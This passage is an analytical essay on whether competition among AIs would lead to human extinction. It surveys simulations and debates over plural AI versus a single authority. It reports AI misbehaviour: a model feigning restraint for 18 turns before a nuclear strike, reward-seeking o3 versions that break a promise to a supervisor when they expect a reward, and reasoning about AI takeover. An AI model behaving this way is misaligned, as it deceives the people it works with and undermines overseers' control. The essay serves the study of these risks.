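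The result for plentiful fish is encouraging, but it depends on the simulation enforcing rules in a way no agent could corrupt. The agents only had to agree on a rule, whereas AIs under full competition would also have to make it binding. The result for severe scarcity seems to fit Arnold's fear that cooperation ends when resources are no longer abundant. However, no fishing rule could have fed all five agents in that case, so the result is weak evidence about whether AIs abandon their partners when there is still enough for everyone.

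These experiments also leave out most of the inequality that makes the argument about competition worrying. As *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* points out, all agents in the original GovSim have the same role and the same right to harvest. Each could ruin the others by overharvesting, so each had a reason to value the others' restraint. People facing much stronger AIs would have little to offer in return for restraint, and their position might be closer to that of the fish in the simulation, which the agents harvest but don't bargain with.

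METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together during a test although nobody had asked them to. This weakens the first premise, but it is not evidence that such cooperation would include people.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Everyone who shares a fishery has a reason to cooperate, but two states that claim the same territory can't both have it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put models in charge of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

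Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and disclosed the change only to that model.

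At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games (20 out of 21). King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for threats, which is also correct because both sides made nuclear signals in the same share of games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war.

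No model ever used any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Opponents backed down only 25 per cent of the time after nuclear threats and strikes. The models did not reach a settlement by making concessions, although Fearon's theory holds that rivals can nearly always find one that both prefer to war. Their behaviour supports the first premise, since an agreement to stop competing would require some parties to accept less than they wanted.

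GPT-5.2's record bears on the third premise. In games without a deadline, it usually showed restraint, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. Its restraint put it at a disadvantage because the other models learned that they could escalate without much risk. When a deadline made defeat final, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight games. In one of them, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint before launching a large nuclear attack, which an accident then made larger.

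Restrained players, like the doves in the hawk-dove game, did much better with one another than with aggressive opponents. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, although one side slowly lost territory to the other. Two copies of Claude fought a nuclear war that ended on the seventh turn.

An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros is closer to natural selection. It collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas in evolutionary tournaments, where more successful strategies become more common. OpenAI's models cooperated readily, which Payne describes as catastrophic for them in hostile environments. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that betrayed it. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Cooperation was a handicap among hostile players, which fits the third premise, but an agent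 can avoid much of it by choosing whom to cooperate with.

The crisis games may exaggerate how readily AIs would fight. Payne gave the leaders personalities, including one who liked taking risks, and in some scenarios he told a model that its opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner and a loser, so a model received no credit for a compromise that left both sides reasonably satisfied. The deaths were simulated, and a player that knows this may use weapons it would otherwise avoid. Payne had no human players for comparison, although he cites an earlier study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

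All three models in Payne's games are out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that militaries already use such systems for advice.

### How training resembles selection

The models in these games had already finished training. Training also resembles selection. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The possible answers are like a population, and a reward is like having more offspring.

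The mathematics can be identical. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the make-up of a population changes:

rate of change of x = x × (f − F)

where x is a type's share of the population, f is its success and F is the average success. Types that do better than average become more common. Some learning rules follow the same equation if each adjustment to the model is very small.

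Hendrycks used the Price equation in his argument about selfish AIs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for this kind of training. Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and one round of training makes those answers 10 per cent more common and the others 10 per cent less common. The trait's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent. This happens whether the grader was rewarding the trait itself or something that tends to accompany it. Soubki and colleagues call the second case "trait hitchhiking".

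In a test of this idea, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint suggesting one of the four answers, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. For a model that is bad at arithmetic, following a hint that is right half the time is better than guessing, which is right a quarter of the time. When at least half the hints in training were right, the model learned to follow almost any hint, including wrong ones. Following hints became more common because it often accompanied correct answers, even though the grader never rewarded it directly.

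Concern for people could disappear in the same way. If AIs that cared about people tended to work more slowly, training for speed would make such concern rarer, even if nobody intended it. The same process would make concern more common if caring AIs tended to do better work. The experiment supports the general mechanism behind the third premise, but not its claim about which traits become rarer.

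Soubki and colleagues also found in a simpler simulation that a trait can't spread if no answer displays it. Their arithmetic training produced only 12,800 answers per run, so behaviour that occurs once in a million answers would probably not have appeared. The finding offers limited protection in commercial training, where a run produces far more answers and gives rare behaviour many more chances to earn a reward.

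Training still differs from selection among free competitors in ways that matter to the argument.

| | Training one model | Selection among free AIs |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The model's possible answers | Separate AIs with their own resources |
| What counts as success | A score that developers choose | Gaining resources and making copies |
| What happens to less successful variants | They become less likely answers | They lose resources and may disappear |
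| Who can stop or reverse the process | The developers | Nobody, under full competition |

Developers who notice that training is spreading an unwanted trait can change the scores or return to an earlier version. This makes them breeders in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Their control is a reason to doubt that present AI development amounts to full competition, though it extends only to the traits they notice.

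### Good behaviour that depends on a grader

Developers might miss traits such as reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number in a prompt with stray text suggesting that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer one coding style and the developer prefers another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the first style 70 per cent of the time and the second copy used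 it 30 per cent of the time, the 40-point gap would measure how far the model followed the grader's preference over the developer's.

This gap tended to grow during training, and the model's honesty depended increasingly on what it thought the grader wanted. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then do a task that required the tool. A late version of the model was much more likely than an early one to keep or break its promise depending on which it believed would be rewarded. To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to exploit its graders. On one coding preference, the gap rose from 33 points to 86.

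The finding bears on Arnold's assumption that early AIs are at least somewhat nice. If an AI treats people well only because it expects a reward, it might stop once people no longer grade it. Such an AI never had any concern for people, so selection would not need many generations to remove it. Competition could then kill everyone in less time, which makes the fifth premise easier to meet.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The post *Physics of RL* proposes that variety in training is one such pressure and makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward 1 per cent of the time, while working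 out what the grader rewards can earn one on every task. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking takes over if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

By the same reasoning, AIs that competed in many environments might come to value whatever helps in all of them, such as energy and computing power. Such AIs would resemble the growth-maximising agents that worry Carlsmith. But the evidence so far concerns models that seek a grader's approval, and nobody knows what such a model would pursue without one.

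Reward-seeking may also be avoidable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Some training methods may let a model with good motives score almost as well as one motivated only by its score, and training would then do little to replace the good motives. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 before it had any safety training, so their results may overstate the problem in the models people use.

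### Where experiments stop

Small disadvantages are hard to detect in any of these experiments. If sparing people reduced an AI's chance of winning each contest from 50 to 49 per cent, researchers would need roughly 10,000 contests to distinguish the effect from luck, and Payne's tournament had 21. Yet a disadvantage that small could matter a lot to AIs competing for fixed resources over hundreds of rounds.

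People supplied the computers, wrote the rules and decided when each experiment ended. The models couldn't keep their simulated profits or use them to make more copies of themselves, and one that lost could play again. None of the experiments can show how AIs would behave over many generations if they owned resources, copied themselves and had no human overseer.

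## Whether rivalry among AIs protects people, and what ending it would cost

Many people think ending competition among AIs would be more dangerous than allowing it. They expect people to be safer among many AIs that check one another than under one AI that nobody can check, and they see an authority strong enough to end the rivalry as the real threat.

### The case for many AIs

In *Plural AI*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk AI creates. Naam, a technologist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, groups AI with the printing press and the internet, not with nuclear weapons. He points out that rulers have often called such technologies too dangerous for ordinary people. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Naam thinks the pope had reason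 to fear printing only because it threatened the Church.

Naam wants as many people as possible to have powerful AI, so that defenders everywhere can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He expects break-ins to get worse at first, because attackers adapt faster. He also wants developers to use one another's AIs to check their own. In a shorter post, Naam puts the burden of proof on people who would rather rely on a single trusted AI. He writes that their fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. A reader replied that diversity isn't always good, and imagined a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

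Naam said he would change his mind only if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". But the argument about competition could be sound even if no single model posed that risk. In Critch's production web, each firm's AI only tries to produce as much as it can, and people die from what all the firms do together. Naam's historical examples also come from societies in which every rival needed people to work and fight for it. They are strong evidence against trusting a single ruler, but weaker evidence that rivalry among AIs would be safe.

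In a 2026 speech reported in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Ridley*, the science writer Matt Ridley predicted an ecosystem of AI species, each held in check by the others. He said that viruses and sharks kill people, but no predator ever takes over, because everything else is competing for the same resources. Humans are the obvious exception. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that humans and their livestock make up about 96 per cent of the world's mammals by weight. Even where no species dominates, an ecosystem doesn't protect any particular member.

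In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and that restraint took hold after others acquired the bomb. But the United States kept its monopoly for four years after 1945 without using the bomb again, so the monopoly can't be the whole explanation. Deterrence also protects those who can retaliate or who have an ally that will, and people living among much stronger AIs would need such an ally.

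### From restraining each other to protecting people

Rivals can restrain one another for decades without protecting a weaker party. In the twentieth century, Norway, Britain, Japan, the Soviet Union and other countries competed for whales in the Antarctic. None could keep the others out, and in the 1940s they agreed to limit the total catch. The agreement didn't divide the catch among countries, so each fleet raced to kill as many whales as it could before the season closed. The number of Antarctic blue whales fell from more than 200,000 to a few hundred. Governments eventually banned hunting blue whales, and in the 1980s they banned nearly all commercial whaling, partly because many voters cared about whales.

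For rivalry among AIs to protect people, at least one AI must lose something when another harms them. That AI must notice the harm in time, which may be difficult if the harm is slow, and be able to stop it without using more resources than it is willing to give up. It must also turn down bribes. Suppose AI A could gain 10 units by building over a region, AI B values the people there at 2 units, and B could stop A by spending 1. B would rather spend 1 than lose 2, so it would step in. But if A offers B 3 units to stand aside, both AIs do better and the people die. A could offer up to 10 units without ending up worse off, so B would refuse every such offer only if it valued the people at more than 11.

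Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, suggests that an AI that didn't care about people might still protect them if it thought their extinction would help its rivals more than itself. It might also be too busy with its rivals to attack people, who could use the time to recover some strength. Wu compares having one AI with having several in three cases, and prefers several in each.

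| Case | One AI rules | Several AIs compete |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | It enslaves people, then ignores or eliminates them | The same could happen, but rivals may block an extermination |
| Intermediate | People depend on how much weight it gives them | People can side with the AIs that support them |
| Best | It helps people, but nobody can correct its mistakes | The others can correct or punish an AI that goes wrong |

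An AI that people asked to make them happy might drug them all, as the rulers do in the novel *Brave New World*. Nobody could stop it if it ruled alone, but rival AIs might be able to.

However, Wu assumes that no AI can destroy or control another, and the correction in the best case relies on rules that AIs and people agreed on in advance. Both assumptions limit the competition, so Wu's comparison supports rivalry under rules, not full competition. Wu also quotes a Chinese proverb in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam. The fisherman can profit because he is stronger than both, whereas people would be weaker than either AI.

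### If one AI in ten is aligned

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the case for several AIs more precisely in *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, people have about a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this second outcome would be safer, since people would have powerful advocates and could join coalitions, as small states do.

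Whether they are right depends on how many aligned AIs people need. The table gives the chance of having enough, assuming each AI's values are independent of the others'.

| Number of AIs | One aligned AI is enough | People need a majority | Every AI must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% | Practically zero |

One aligned AI might be enough if it could defend the Earth against everyone else or buy the planet's safety. If the AIs settled the planet's fate by force or by vote, most of them would have to be aligned. If any single AI could poison the air, all of them would have to be aligned, and each additional AI would add to the danger. The thought experiment therefore supports having several AIs mainly if defence is easy.

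The values of different AIs probably wouldn't be independent either. Companies use similar training methods and data, so a flaw in one AI is likely to appear in others. If all the AIs were aligned or misaligned together, every figure in the table would be 10 per cent, however many AIs there were.

The aligned share could also fall below its initial 10 per cent because, according to the third premise, AIs that spare people lose ground under full competition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't model this, though they mention that aligned AIs might be slightly less capable because of their constraints. They accept that people could die as bystanders in a long war among AIs. They write that if such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer.

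### When one AI survives and when several do

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then ask which outcome to expect. In their simplest model, the first AI to become powerful attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first AI is left alone in the world if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how much later the second AI started. The time that an AI takes to become powerful makes no difference, because it is the same for both and cancels out.

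Suppose one AI needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and a second AI, which starts 51 days later, needs 50 days to prepare a defence. The defence is ready on day 101, one day after the attack. If both AIs had fewer resources and took 50% longer to prepare, the attack would come on day 150 and the defence would be ready on day 126, so both would survive. Limiting the resources of all AIs can therefore help the one that is behind.

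Someone who expects the lag to last months, while attacks and defences take only days, might put the chance of a single survivor at 92 per cent or more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that the lag will be longer than the attack time and that defence will take longer than attack, so by their estimates the more likely outcome is the one they consider more dangerous.

The more AIs there are, the less likely it is that one defeats all the others. If an AI had an independent 92 per cent chance of defeating each of nine rivals, its chance of defeating all nine would be about 47 per cent. Whether it should attack also depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose victory is worth 100 units to an AI, peace 60 and a failed attack 50. It should attack if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If the surviving rivals would punish a failed attack so severely that failure was worth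 0, the chance would have to be above 60 per cent.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. This seems to contradict Fearon, who blames private information for many wars, but Fearon's rivals can bargain, and better information helps them find terms. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs cannot make bargains they trust, so the leading AI would mostly learn from better information that an attack would work.

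They suggest making AIs more different from one another, so that no single attack works on all of them, though they admit this could make it harder to align them all. Developers could also fix weaknesses in their systems before release. These measures would help AIs survive one another, but people would still need some of the survivors to protect them.

### Many powers, none of which shares your values

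Carlsmith asks whether many powers would help a person if none of them shared that person's values. He starts from the idea that values are fragile, meaning that two slightly different sets of values lead to very different futures when powerful agents pursue them as hard as they can. If one AI with slightly wrong values would fill the universe with paperclips, a hundred such AIs might divide it up and fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins, which would be no better for someone who cares about none of these things.

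Carlsmith thinks many people feel that a balance of power would make such a future less bad, but he hasn't found a convincing explanation of why it would. Having more AIs makes it more likely that one of them has exactly the right values, but that may still be very unlikely. Rivals might stop each AI from pursuing its goals to extremes, but an AI confined to a tenth of the universe could still do so there. He also considers whether agents who constantly deal with one another might create something better than any of them intended, as people in a free society sometimes do. He would like someone to explain how this would work.

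His question is about how good the future would be, but survival requires less. An AI can let people live without sharing their views on art or justice. It only needs to want them to live, or to have some other reason not to harm them. The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one has such a reason.

Carlsmith also gives a reason why rivalry could discourage AIs from seizing power. Suppose an AI expects to get 20 units in a world that people run, and 100 if it takes over alone. If it needs nine allies with other goals, and they divide the gains equally, it gets only 10, so it does better by leaving people in charge. This protects people only while they are still in control and AIs would need many allies to overthrow them.

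### What a single ruler could do

If people can't rely on rivalry for protection, someone has to limit it, and whoever can restrain every AI can also oppress everyone. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states depend on finding successors who believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, future leaders who see the outside world may lose faith, but keeping them isolated makes the country fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals and so wouldn't face this dilemma, which is why Caplan considered movement towards one the great political danger.

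In a 2008 book chapter, he guessed at a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. His guesses show how much protection he thought people get from having more than one government.

AI could make such a regime more durable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, foreign enemies, resistance at home and the death of leaders have ended totalitarian regimes. A regime with much better AI than anyone else could defeat its enemies and detect resistance before it spread. It could also put in charge an AI that never died or changed its goals. In a very rough calculation, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent. It adds that strong international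 institutions might be needed to control other dangers, and that it doesn't know how to weigh one risk against the other.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Dean Ball warns in *These Parchment Barriers* that with AI, rulers may no longer need people's cooperation. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, and he regards concentrated power as the most serious long-term danger. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel focuses on whom AI soldiers and police would obey. He wrote in March 2026, after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and the US Department of War had declared the company a supply chain risk. Patel saw the dispute as an early warning because he expects AIs to do 99 per cent of military, government and private work within 20 years.

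People who live under a bad government can sometimes leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that nobody could leave a world government. Nobody could escape an AI that controlled the solar system, either.

A tyranny might keep people alive in misery for thousands of years, which some would consider worse than extinction. Anyone comparing the two dangers has to judge how bad each would be as well as how likely.

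### Decay, and suppressing rivals early

Even a well-meaning authority might not stay that way. Hanson has argued that large systems, such as firms, legal codes and empires, tend to decay as they age, and that competition normally replaces them with younger ones. A world government would have no competitor to replace it, so everyone could decline with it.

This matters because an authority would have to last. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 20 per cent chance of being bad from the start, and after that a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in each century. Unlimited rivalry has no initial risk, but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each century. Rivalry is then safer for about the first 2,500 years, after which the authority is safer. If Hanson is right that the authority's risk of failure grows with age, rivalry might remain safer. If competition among AIs would kill people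 within 80 years, as Arnold fears, the authority is safer almost immediately.

A decaying authority could also expose people to both dangers. It might oppress them for centuries, then lose control and let competition resume among AIs it had never taught to live with people.

Another drawback, which Carlsmith raises, is that an authority that wanted to prevent growth-maximising agents from taking over might have to suppress new agents before they grew. If it waited until an agent was plainly dangerous, it would have little time to stop it. An agent that starts with a billionth of all resources and doubles its share every year still has only about a thousandth after 20 years, but has more than half after 29.

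Acting early means acting on weak evidence. Suppose that one in 10,000 new agents is dangerous, and that a test detects 99 per cent of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million new agents, the authority would stop 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Stopping so many harmless agents would be terrible if they had minds that mattered morally, and many of them might have created something valuable. To test every new agent, the authority would also have to watch every computer capable of running one.

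The authority might not have to be a single ruler. Several powers could together enforce a few narrow rules, such as a ban on attacking the Earth, and watch one another as the branches of a government do. Narrow rules reduce the danger of tyranny. But an AI that can copy itself needs no allies to expand, so the other powers would still need enough surveillance to notice every attempt.

### Whether anyone has described a safe version

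In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Arnold recalls Hanson's objection that stopping all harmful competition would take an absurd amount of power, and that many ways of building such a power would bring stagnation. Arnold agrees and says this is why the problem is hard. But he has not seen anyone describe how to avoid a bad future for any length of time without some process that is "pretty godlike".

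One commenter accepted everything up to that point, but added that nobody had described a plausible way to avoid a bad future with a godlike process either. The commenter compared the present to 1712, when the first industrial steam engines appeared. A far-sighted observer then might have predicted trains and steamships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and a detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed or done harm. The commenter also thought that centralising power today would give it to leaders who seemed cruel and unenlightened. The commenter supported muddling through only because they saw no alternative.

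Arnold concedes that people might muddle through until they work out lasting safeguards, and says that his own hopes involve some muddling too. But he still thinks it possible to reason ahead about what any solution must include. He argues that someone who saw the first steam train and didn't realise that everything would change would have been badly prepared for what followed.

He also suggested an alternative to a godlike authority: sending uploaded people to every star at once, while resources were still plentiful. With a head start of perhaps ten years over hollow, expansionist AIs, some of them might find a way to make things go well. Arnold isn't satisfied with the plan. It could lead to terrible wars, and some of the uploaded people might use their isolation to create and torture other minds. He also doesn't believe they would get a ten-year start.

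The commenter's objection is strongest against building a permanent authority now, when nobody knows how to make one safe. It is weaker against preparing for one, or against temporary limits that people could later change. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis favours global governance and surveillance, but a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes him as saying that the strength of the case for them is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The comment also notes that he goes on to discuss the dangers.

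Some people hope to keep the benefits of rivalry without a permanent ruler. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests using monitoring to keep people in control, and keeping aligned AIs far enough ahead to stop misaligned ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. This would give people the protectors that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for, and stop competition from eroding the protectors' lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that Barak's plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz thinks the proposed alternatives to putting AIs in charge are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AIs.

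A ban would also need an enforcer, but a much weaker one. It would have to watch chip factories and large data centres, which people can still find and shut down, but it would not have to overpower a superintelligence. It could also be temporary, since people could later lift the ban, whereas they might never be able to take power back from an AI that ruled them.
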